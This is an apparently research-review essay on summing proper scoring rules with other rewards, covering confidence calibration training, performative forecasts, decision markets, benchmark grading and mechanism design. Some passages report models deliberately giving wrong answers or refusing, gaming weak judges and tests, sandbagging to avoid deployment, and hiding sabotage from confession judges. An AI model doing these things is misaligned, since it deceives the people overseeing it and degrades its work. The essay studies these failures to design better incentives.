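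### When models give wrong answers on purpose

Damani and colleagues built a small task to test the prediction about the logarithmic score. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. Under the Brier sum, the model was right 34.4% of the time. Under the logarithmic sum, it answered −1 with confidence 0 almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

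The same reward did less harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one paragraph. Accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% with the Brier score, and Damani and colleagues saw no deliberate errors. They suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model.

Later work did find the problem on ordinary tasks. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on maths problems with the logarithmic sum frequently ended in refusals. In the paper's example, the model claims not to recognise an equation, answers "Unable to determine" and gives a confidence of 0.001. On practical datasets, Tan and colleagues found that models gave up on some questions and attempted others. Rewards that passed their test resisted this selective giving up, which would be harder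 to notice because average accuracy may fall only a little.

### A sum of decisions about whether to answer

The RLCR reward can also be built from a simpler one. Suppose a user sets a threshold t, and a model earns 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. If its answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p − t on average, so the model should answer only if p is above t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains models on rewards of this kind, with the threshold written in the prompt.

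We can treat a stated confidence of q as a commitment to answer at every threshold below q and abstain at every threshold above it. Integrating the rewards over all thresholds gives q − q²/2 for a correct answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which are the RLCR rewards.

At each threshold, reporting q = p is one of the best choices, and a more likely answer is never worth less than a less likely one. Adding the threshold rewards together preserves both properties, so RLCR has them too. Tan and colleagues show that any non-negative weighting of the thresholds also preserves them. With β = 2, the reward is no longer such a sum. It equals twice the RLCR reward minus one point for each correct answer, and subtracting that point makes errors attractive.

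### What happened in training

Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To create uncertainty, they removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question. They trained another copy of the model on 15,000 maths problems, and repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness reward only | Calibration error, RLCR |
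|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. Calibration improved each time too, though much less for Qwen3-8B than for the others.

RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence, but this seems to explain only a small part of the improvement. When the model trained for correctness alone received the same instructions, its calibration error on HotpotQA was still 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

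A separate classifier can do nearly as well. Damani and colleagues trained a second 7B model to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on maths. But this approach requires training and running two models.

### Evidence that the sum can reduce accuracy

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found larger losses. They trained several models on maths problems or programming tasks, and compared training with a correctness reward, with RLCR, and with their method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), which rewards answers and confidence separately. The table gives the accuracy of each.

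| Model and test | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 41.6% | 38.3% | 43.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 36.3% | 28.8% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0% | 26.7% | 31.4% |

AIME is a hard competition with 30 problems a year. Each model attempted the 2024 problems four times, so the 7.2-point gap in the first row is about nine answers out of 120. The losses on other tests and models make chance a less likely explanation.

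Part of the measured loss in accuracy may come from asking the model to state its confidence. Across five maths tests, Qwen3-8B trained only for correctness scored 60.4% when it just had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. RLCR scored 56.5% and DCPO scored 60.8%.

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between gradients. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises an objective fastest. Their proof considers the model's possible responses to one question and makes three assumptions:

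- The model's average confidence is higher than its accuracy.
- Its correct responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.
- The calibration gradient acts only through average confidence, with accuracy treated as a fixed target.

Making correct responses more frequent then raises average confidence, which is already too high. The accuracy gradient pushes towards this change, while the calibration gradient pushes against it.

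The conflict depends largely on the third assumption, which holds the target accuracy fixed. Suppose a model is right half the time and states a confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong, for an average of 0.90. If it becomes right only 40% of the time, its average confidence falls to 0.89, which is closer to the old accuracy of 0.50. But its accuracy is now 0.40, so the gap between confidence and accuracy has grown from 0.40 to 0.49. Shifting probability from wrong to correct responses raises accuracy by at least as much as it raises average confidence, so when the target moves with accuracy, the conflict disappears for an overconfident model whose penalty is the squared gap.

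RLCR also scores each response separately, and for an overconfident model its Brier term favours correct answers. In the example, a correct response earns 0.998 and a wrong one earns −0.72, a difference of 1.72, compared with 1 for correctness alone. The proof therefore doesn't explain why RLCR lost accuracy in these experiments.

Low confidence may be a better explanation. If a model states the same confidence q whether it is right or wrong, a correct response receives 2q more reward than a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.1 the difference is only 0.2, so once a model has learned to state low confidence on hard problems, solving them adds less reward. This would fit the results for Qwen3-8B, which lost accuracy on AIME but not on the easier MATH-500. The explanation is only partial, since some training methods rescale rewards and can change the size of such differences.

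### How the theorem and the loss can both be true

The theorem describes only the best policy, so a change that raises the reward can still lower accuracy.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Its expected reward is 0.36 − 0.35², or about 0.24. A second policy, right 55% of the time with a confidence of 0.55, earns about 0.30. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the reward but lowers accuracy by five percentage points. A third policy, right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.60, would earn 0.36. The theorem still holds even if training moves from the first policy to the second and stops there.

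By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the RLCR reward is hackable with respect to accuracy, even though its best policy is also the most accurate one. Experiments differ on whether training actually raises the reward while lowering accuracy. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, also trained Qwen3-8B on maths. Across eight maths tests, its accuracy was 64.2% with a correctness reward, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with DCPO. The two groups used different training software and tests, so it is hard to tell why only one group's model lost accuracy.

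### Rewarding the answer and the confidence separately

Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. GRPO samples several responses to the same question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

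Adding a confidence score to a correctness reward can credit the wrong part of a response. Suppose a model gives two wrong responses to a hard question. The one with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01, and the one with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81. Training then encourages the whole first response, including reasoning that was no better than the second's. If the model tends to report low confidence after giving up early, training may encourage it to give up.

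DCPO gives the reasoning and answer tokens an advantage based on correctness, and gives the tokens that state the confidence a separate advantage based on calibration. The confidence reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence q and a target. The target is halfway between the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the fraction of responses in the group that are correct. If six of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for a wrong one. Averaging over the group makes the target less noisy.

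As Tan and colleagues point out, this confidence reward is not proper. Reporting the median minimises expected absolute error, so a model that couldn't tell its correct responses from its wrong ones would do best to report 0.875 in this example, although only 75% are correct. Ma and colleagues prove that separate training gives calibrated confidence, but the proof assumes a strictly proper score, which their experiments do not use. Even so, DCPO's average calibration error on the five maths tests was 0.128, slightly lower than RLCR's 0.139.

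Ma and colleagues tested the effect of separation by removing it from DCPO and keeping the rest of the method. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and calibration error doubled to 0.258.

Pavlenko and colleagues developed a more general method, *Blockwise Advantage Estimation*, which divides a response into blocks and gives each block its own reward and advantage. It is difficult to choose what to compare a later block with. Four responses to one question all start from the same prompt, but when the confidence block begins, some already contain a correct answer and others don't.

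Suppose the two correct responses report 0.9 and 0.7, and the two wrong ones report 0.8 and 0.4. Their Brier rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.64 and −0.16, with an average of −0.225. Both correct responses are above that average, so training would encourage the report of 0.7 just because it followed a correct answer. Pavlenko and colleagues instead compare correct responses only with each other, and do the same for wrong responses. The advantages become 0.04 and −0.04 for the correct pair, and −0.24 and 0.24 for the wrong pair. This method needs no extra sampling, but it is unreliable when a group contains very few correct or very few wrong responses.

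The method roughly matched RLCR's accuracy and had lower calibration error. With Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 75.1%, against 75.0% for RLCR, and its calibration error was 0.032 against 0.043. With a smaller 3B model, accuracy was 67.9% against 68.7%, and calibration error was 0.030 against 0.059. The accuracy differences are within the margin of error. RLCR therefore had no accuracy loss in these experiments for separation to fix.

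Separating the two rewards made a clear difference with the logarithmic score. The weight limit exists because a model can improve its confidence score by choosing a worse answer. If the answer's tokens receive only the correctness reward, that improvement doesn't increase their reward, and the confidence score can be unbounded. Pavlenko and colleagues trained this way and did not see the earlier kind of refusal. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 69.7% after 512 steps, below the Brier version's 75.1%, but rose to 76.7% after 1,024.

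Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler separation. They first trained a model for correctness, then applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. This avoided the collapse to empty answers. Accuracy was 62.0%, almost the same as RLCR's, but calibration error was 0.08, compared with RLCR's 0.03. They suggest that a model already trained for correctness may be a poor starting point, or that learning both tasks together helps.

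### Confidence levels the model never tries

A model can learn from the reward for a confidence of 0.3 only if it sometimes reports 0.3. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three models before this kind of training and found that fewer than 5% had a confidence below 0.5. Most wrong answers also had high confidence.

They show why this slows learning. Suppose the model can report one of several confidence levels. If it reports level i with probability πᵢ, that level's expected reward is uᵢ, and the current average reward is J, then the gradient for level i is

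πᵢ(uᵢ − J).

The factor πᵢ makes the gradient small for any level that the model rarely reports, however high that level's expected reward. For example, suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right and the model reports 0.9 with probability 0.99 and 0.3 with probability 0.01. The expected Brier rewards are −0.57 for reporting 0.9 and −0.21 for reporting 0.3. The gradient towards the honest report, 0.3, is about 0.0036. If the model reported each level half the time, the gradient would be 0.09, about 25 times as large.

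Sampling more responses helps only a little. If 1% of the model's responses include a suitable confidence, a group of eight has about an 8% chance of containing at least one such response.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but it did not get better at giving higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones. Its confidence mostly moved between a few high levels. Accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a hard maths test than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

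*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It trained a 14B model on trivia questions with a correctness reward plus a Brier score. Over 437 steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. It did little tuning, so better settings might have worked. But reporting confidence honestly had the highest expected reward throughout, and the model did not learn to do it.

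Wang and colleagues address this by widening the range of reported confidence before reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace each stated confidence with a target halfway between the response's own correctness and the question's success rate. They then train the model to imitate equal numbers of these examples at each target level. The model copies the confidence from all the examples but the reasoning only from correct ones, so it learns to report low confidence without learning bad reasoning.

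When RLCR started from this model, its calibration error on maths fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. On other kinds of reasoning, its calibration error fell from 0.312 to 0.182. DCPO's calibration error also fell, from 0.122 to 0.104 on maths and from 0.324 to 0.173 on other reasoning, so separating the rewards had not solved this problem either.

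## Honesty when another reward depends on the report

In RLCR, the correctness reward doesn't distort stated confidence because, for a given answer, it is the same at every confidence level. Many other rewards do depend on stated confidence. Human raters may prefer answers that sound sure, and a newspaper may publish only bold forecasts. The sum of such a reward and a proper score is generally not proper, and the size of the distortion depends on the weights.

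### A bonus for sounding confident

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability p and reports q. The total reward is a Brier score with weight β, plus a bonus of b times q. Its expected value is

−β(q − p)² − βp(1 − p) + bq.

The slope with respect to q is −2β(q − p) + b, which is zero at

q = p + b/(2β).

With β = 1 and b = 0.2, the forecaster maximizes its expected total reward by reporting 0.1 above its belief, or 1 if its belief is above 0.9. For example, a forecaster whose belief is 0.5 expects a total reward of −0.15 from reporting 0.5 and −0.14 from reporting 0.6.

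Even a tiny bonus shifts the report, because the expected Brier score is nearly flat around the honest answer. Exaggerating by 0.01 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0001 and gains 0.002 from the bonus. Raising the Brier score's weight β to 10 reduces the shift from 0.1 to 0.01, but no finite weight removes it.

A reader who knows b and β can correct most reports by subtracting the shift. A report of 1 can't be corrected this way, because it could come from any belief between 0.9 and 1. The reader also can't correct reports when the bonus comes from human raters and nobody knows how strongly they favour confidence.

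Other proper scores give different shifts. If G is the convex function behind the score, the shift at a report q is b/(βG″(q)). For the Brier score, G″ is 2 everywhere, so the shift is the same at every report. For the logarithmic score, G″(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), so the shift is (b/β)q(1 − q), which is smaller for extreme reports than for moderate ones. With b = 0.2 and β = 1, it is 0.05 at a report of 0.5 and about 0.002 at 0.99.

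### A bonus for reaching a threshold

Suppose forecasters get a fixed bonus of 0.04 for any report of at least 0.8, on top of a Brier score with a weight of 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is p, with p below 0.8, expects to lose (0.8 − p)² by reporting 0.8 instead of p. This loss is smaller than the bonus when p is above 0.6. Forecasters whose beliefs are between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore report 0.8, and all others report honestly.

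This bonus distorts fewer reports than the previous one, but readers cannot recover the original beliefs from the distorted reports, because a report of 0.8 may stand for any belief between 0.6 and 0.8. If the forecasters' beliefs are accurate and spread evenly over that range, events they call 80% likely happen only about 70% of the time.

The width of the distorted range is √(bonus/β), where β is the honesty weight. Quadrupling β only halves the range, from 0.2 to 0.1, whereas it would cut the shift from the linear bonus to a quarter. Raising the honesty weight is therefore less effective against a bonus with a cut-off than against a linear one.

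### Forecasts that change the outcome

The honesty score can also contain a second reward. The expected Brier score includes the term −p(1 − p), which is lower when the event is less predictable. This term has not affected incentives so far because the report could not change p. If publishing a forecast changes p, the term rewards the forecaster for making the event more predictable.

Researchers call a forecast *performative* when publishing it can affect the event it predicts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses f(q) for the probability of the event after the forecaster reports q. A forecast q is honest in this setting if it is still right after publication, meaning f(q) = q.

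For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 70%, and each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the actual chance by a quarter of a point. The honest forecast is 70%, and its expected Brier score is −0.21. A forecast of 80% raises the actual chance to 72.5%. It loses about 0.006 for inaccuracy, but the event is easier to predict, so the expected score rises to −0.205, the highest any forecast can achieve.

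More generally, if the probability moves by α for each unit of movement in the forecast, with α below one half, the best report q exceeds the actual probability by α(q − ½), provided q lies between 0 and 1. Forecasts therefore move away from 50%. A larger weight on the Brier score does not correct this, because it multiplies the hidden bonus by the same amount.

The forecaster may also have a choice between several honest forecasts. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

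f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest. Under the Brier score, the best report is that a run is certain. This makes the actual chance 94.6% and gives an expected score of −0.054, compared with −0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%. The AI has no stake in the bank, but its score is higher if the bank almost certainly fails than if it probably survives.

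Switching to another strictly proper score does not solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for each such score there are cases in which the only honest forecast is not the best one. They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes under the quadratic score, with 948 randomly generated ways for the forecast to influence the outcome. The average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. The simulations used simple linear relationships between forecast and outcome, so this figure is only a rough guide to real forecasts.

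### Repairs for forecasts that change the outcome

For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit, some proper scores can keep the error as small as the designer likes. Oesterheld and colleagues use exponential scores, but these penalize mistakes at some probabilities far more than at others. To keep the error below 0.01 when the probability can move as far as the forecast does, the score has to penalize a mistake near 2/3 about 130,000 times as heavily as the same mistake near 1/2. The researchers also prove that every score with such a tight error limit has similarly uneven penalties, and that with three or more outcomes no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small.

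Another approach is to change how the forecaster learns. Training fits each new forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, as if those outcomes were fixed. In the 70% example, a forecaster who starts at 80% moves to 72.5%, 70.6% and 70.2%, approaching the honest forecast. The forecasts still affect the world, but the training does not reward that effect. Where several forecasts are honest, the starting point determines which one the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, starting at 50% leads to 10%, and starting at 70% leads to 90%.

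Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the hidden bonus directly. Their method needs n comparable cases under the same forecast. If the event happens in a fraction r of them, the penalty is

(r − q)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term cancels the part of the penalty that comes from chance, so the average penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual probability. In the 70% example, the average penalty is zero for an honest forecast and 0.0056 for a forecast of 80%. All three honest forecasts about the bank have an average penalty of zero, so the AI no longer gains from causing a run. But the method works only for repeated events, and a designer cannot observe the same bank run several times.

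In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) gives a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model where audits are possible.

### Forecasts that guide a decision

Forecasts often affect outcomes because someone acts on them. One response is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. If the forecasts affect the outcome only by changing which action is chosen, the probability of the outcome given each action doesn't depend on the forecasts, so an honest set of forecasts always exists. However, only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked.

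Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. Action A succeeds with probability 0.5 and action B with probability 0.25, and the decision maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the expected Brier score is −0.25. If the forecaster gives A only a 20% chance but reports B honestly, the decision maker takes B, and the expected score rises to −0.1875. The false forecast for A doesn't lower the score because only the forecast for the action taken is scored.

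The same thing can happen in a *decision market*, where traders improve forecasts for several actions and the organizer then picks one. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) describes a manager choosing between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. Correcting only A's forecast earns the trader nothing, because the manager still hires B. But if the trader also pushes B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader gets paid for the correction.

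Chen and colleagues solve this by having the decision maker choose at random, with a nonzero probability for every action, and divide the score by the probability of the chosen action. If action a has probability d and an expected score of s, it contributes d × s/d = s to the expected total. The total is then a sum of proper scores, one for each action, and the forecaster cannot change the weights by influencing the decision. In the first example, reporting A's chance as 20% now lowers the expected total by 0.09.

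Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty about every action requires the decision maker to sometimes take, at random, an action that looks worse. If the decision maker takes the worse-looking action, B, 5% of the time, the overall chance of success falls from 50% to 48.75%, and scores for B are multiplied by twenty. Making B rarer reduces the loss in success but increases the possible payments without limit. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random.

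A decision maker who cares only about choosing the right action can ask a single expert to recommend one instead of scoring forecasts for every action, as Chen, Kash and Ruberry do in a later article. The decision maker can also pay the expert in proportion to how well the chosen action turns out. The expert then wants the best action to be chosen, but has no reason to report accurate probabilities, because any forecasts that lead to the same action earn the expert the same amount.

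Boeken and colleagues prove that an expert rewarded for the result of a decision will forecast the chosen action honestly if a small proper score is added to the reward. The total reward is the action's result plus Δ times a strictly proper score for the forecast about that action. The proof assumes that the result and the score both lie between 0 and 1, and that the expected results of any two actions differ by more than Δ. An expert who steers the decision maker away from the best action therefore loses more than Δ in expected result and can gain at most Δ from a better forecasting score. The expert does best by leading the decision maker to the best action and reporting its probability honestly.

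In the example, the gap between the actions is 0.25, so Δ can be 0.2. With a score of 1 minus the squared error, honesty earns 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 on average, and steering towards B earns 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.4125. The limit is stricter than necessary here, since steering would earn more than honesty only if the forecasting score had a weight above 4. But the designer has to know how much each result is worth, which Hudson points out is often hard to specify. Forecasts for rejected actions can still be wrong, as long as they do not change the decision.

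Hudson's remedy is to use two or more forecasters and pay each one their proper score minus the average score of the others. This payment also stops two forecasters from colluding. Steering the decision towards an easier prediction problem gains a forecaster nothing, because it raises everyone's score equally. For each action, the decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast. If one forecaster gives A a 20% chance and another honestly says 50%, the decision maker still takes A, and the first forecaster expects to score 0.09 less than the second. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasters are honest about it. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters don't.

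### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Language models face a related conflict when several tests grade the same behaviour. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that abstaining is then never the best response, however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked used this kind of grading.

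A penalty for errors creates a confidence threshold, as the abstention rewards in the previous section do. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 0.75.

Suppose a developer selects models by their average score, and tests with this penalty make up a share w of the grading weight. The other tests have no penalty. The average penalty is wL, so the threshold becomes

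wL/(1 + wL).

If the weight w is 10% and the penalty L is 3, guessing increases the expected reward at any confidence above 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. A model that is 25% sure therefore gets a higher expected reward by answering, although it will be wrong three times out of four. Restoring the 0.75 threshold at the same weight would require a penalty of 30 points.

Accuracy scores can hide the benefit of caution. On the factual test SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains more and makes far fewer errors (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*).

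Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. The table shows the average scores without and with this check. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives the share of the grading weight that the test with a penalty needs for the check to raise the combined score.

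| Model | No penalty: without check, with check | 1-point penalty: without check, with check | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 30% |

At a share of 10%, a developer who looked only at the combined score would reject the check for all four models.

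Kalai and colleagues propose stating the grading rule in each question, which they call an *open rubric*. The model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The developer can still add up the scores, but the model no longer has to use the same threshold on every test, so the best behaviour on each test is also best for the sum.

With open rubrics, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tried. The result at zero penalty needs some care, because there the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. A clear rule doesn't guarantee that a model can follow it. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by never answering.

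### Rewarding a confession separately

All the conflicts above arise because two rewards depend on the same output. OpenAI has tested an alternative in which the model answers and then writes a second output, a *confession*, that lists what the answer should have done and whether it did. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the confession's reward depends only on its honesty, and that the answer keeps its original reward whatever the model confesses.

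They give the example of a hard programming task where a genuine solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick that fools the tests has a 50% chance, so the trick has the higher expected reward. Even if denying the trick would fool the judge of the model's confession half the time, the model would do better to confess if the judge would accept an honest confession more than half the time. That acceptance rate is plausible, since the model can show exactly how the trick works, and checking one admitted fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

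This argument works only if confessing leaves the answer's reward unchanged. Suppose the trick has already earned 1 point, and the judge would accept an honest confession 90% of the time. Confessing brings the expected total to 1.9, and denying brings it to 1.5. If the model lost the point after confessing, the expected total would be only 0.9 for confessing and still 1.5 for denying. Like the threshold bonus above, taking away the point would reward the model for saying that all is well.

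The confession's reward should not influence the answer either. Barak and colleagues found that models confess less reliably when they fail through confusion than when they misbehave intentionally. If the answer were rewarded for the confession as well as for its own quality, a model might therefore prefer an obvious trick to an honest attempt, because the trick is easier to confess.

In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and a weak model that was bad at counting judged both the answer and the confession. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence, such as "(12)", even when the sentence had a different length. During training, the judge got worse at spotting these failures in the answers. The accuracy of the confessions still rose to nearly 100%, even though the same model judged them.

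This supports the argument for faults that are easy to check once someone points them out. Results on other faults were mixed. Confessions generally became more likely to admit bad behaviour after training, but they got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model learns that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%. In most of the failed confessions that Barak and colleagues inspected, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid exceeding 50%.

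A more basic objection is that a model can hide a subtle fault and report that all is well. The judge then has no admitted fault to check and must examine the whole answer, which is as hard as judging the answer without a confession. If the judge could do that reliably, the confession would be much less useful.

Suppose the judge accepts an honest confession with probability v and catches a false denial with probability d. If an accepted statement earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, confessing earns more on average only when v is greater than 1 − d. For an obvious trick, v might be 0.9 and d might be 0.5, so confessing is better. For subtle sabotage, the judge might catch only 1% of false denials and misunderstand and reject 5% of honest confessions. Denying then earns 0.99 on average, while confessing earns 0.95.

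A penalty for denials that the judge catches can reverse this. In the second case, the penalty must be more than 4 points, since 0.99 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.95. The required penalty grows as detection becomes rarer, and if the judge never catches a false denial, no penalty is large enough.

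## Adding and combining truthful mechanisms

The addition rule for truthful rewards applies to the sum of what one agent receives. A mechanism also produces an outcome that several people share, such as a sale, a group decision or a trained model, so "adding" two mechanisms can mean different things. A designer can draw lots to decide which mechanism to use, which preserves truthfulness, or average the two outcomes, which usually destroys it. The designer can also run both mechanisms at once, which preserves truthfulness only if each participant's value for the two outcomes together is the sum of their values for each.

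### Drawing lots between mechanisms

Suppose a designer collects everyone's reports, then uses mechanism A with probability 0.3 and mechanism B with probability 0.7. A participant's expected utility is 0.3 times their expected utility under A plus 0.7 times that under B. This is a weighted sum with fixed weights, so if A and B are truthful, the lottery is truthful too. The proof assumes only that participants judge lotteries by expected utility.

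*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) gives an example from voting. In one scheme, the organizer draws a ranked ballot at random and adopts its first choice. In another, the organizer draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Neither scheme gives voters a reason to lie. A voter whose ballot is drawn gets their first choice by being honest, and a dishonest vote between two options can only help the one the voter likes less. A coin flip between the two schemes is therefore also truthful.

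Gibbard calls all these schemes "unattractive" and proves that no truthful scheme can be very different. If voters rank the options without ties, every truthful scheme is a lottery over schemes that each either count only one voter's ballot or choose between only two fixed options. If there are at least three options, a truthful scheme that never chooses an option everyone ranks below another must be a lottery over dictators.

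Such lotteries can miss good compromises. Suppose Anna values three restaurants at 1, 0.9 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected value of 0.5. The second restaurant would give both of them 0.9, but the lottery never picks it because neither ranks it first.

### Averaging the outcomes

Suppose two people must agree on a thermostat setting between 0 and 1, and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal, which is 0.6 for the first person and 0.2 for the second. "Use the first person's number" is a truthful rule, and so is "use the second person's number". The average of the two rules' outcomes is 0.4. But if the first person reports 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average rises to 0.6, their ideal.

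Choosing between the two rules by coin flip avoids this problem. If the first person reports honestly, the setting is 0.6 or 0.2 with equal probability, for an average distance of 0.2 from their ideal. If they report 1.0, the setting is 1.0 or 0.2, and the average distance doubles to 0.4.

Under averaging, the second person can exaggerate too. If the reports are 1 and 0, neither person can get a setting they prefer by changing their own report, so the setting stays at 0.5, although the average of their ideals is 0.4.

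The proof for lotteries averages utilities, and the average of the utilities generally differs from the utility of the average outcome. The two are equal when utility is linear in the outcome. A person with linear utility always wants the thermostat at one end of its range, so they cannot exaggerate by reporting a more extreme setting, and averaging preserves truthfulness as a lottery does. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies this fact to language models, as described below.

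### Running mechanisms side by side

A bidder's total gain from two second-price auctions is the sum of the gains from each. If the value of each item doesn't depend on whether the bidder wins the other, each bid affects only one term of that sum, so honest bidding is best in both auctions.

Suppose instead that the items are identical and the bidder needs only one, so one item is worth 10 and both together are also worth 10. The highest rival bid in each auction is 6. If the bidder bids 10 in both auctions, they win both items, pay 12 and lose 2. If they bid 10 in only one, they pay 6 and gain 4. An honest bid is also hard to define, because each item is worth 10 if the bidder loses the other and nothing if they win it.

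The opposite problem arises when items are more valuable together. A bidder might value a pair of shoes at 10 and a single shoe at nothing. If the rival bids are 4 and 4, the bidder wins the pair for 8 by bidding 5 for each shoe, and wins nothing by bidding 0 for each. But if the rival bids are 4 and 7, a bidder who bids 5 for each shoe pays 4 for one useless shoe.

Selling both items in a single Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction restores truthfulness. Bidders state a value for every combination of items, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value. Each winner pays the amount by which their presence reduces everyone else's total value. In the example with identical items, suppose each rival bid comes from a different person who wants only that item. The rivals would get a total value of 12 without the bidder but get 6 with the bidder present, so the bidder pays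 6 for one item and gains 4.

In *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms*, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2012) point out that online auctions often have different sellers, and that coordinating them in a single mechanism is impractical.

When values are additive, a designer can change the combined outcome without losing truthfulness. *On Truthful Item-Acquiring Mechanisms for Reward Maximization* (Shan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies situations such as an author submitting several papers to a conference. The author knows the papers' quality and wants as many accepted as possible, but the reviewers' scores are noisy. The paper's "Union Mechanism" starts with a truthful rule for each submission, adds up the acceptance probabilities, and assigns the total to the submissions the author rated highest. If the separate rules give a better submission a probability of 0.7 and a weaker one 0.5, the conference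 accepts the better one for certain and the weaker one with probability 0.2.

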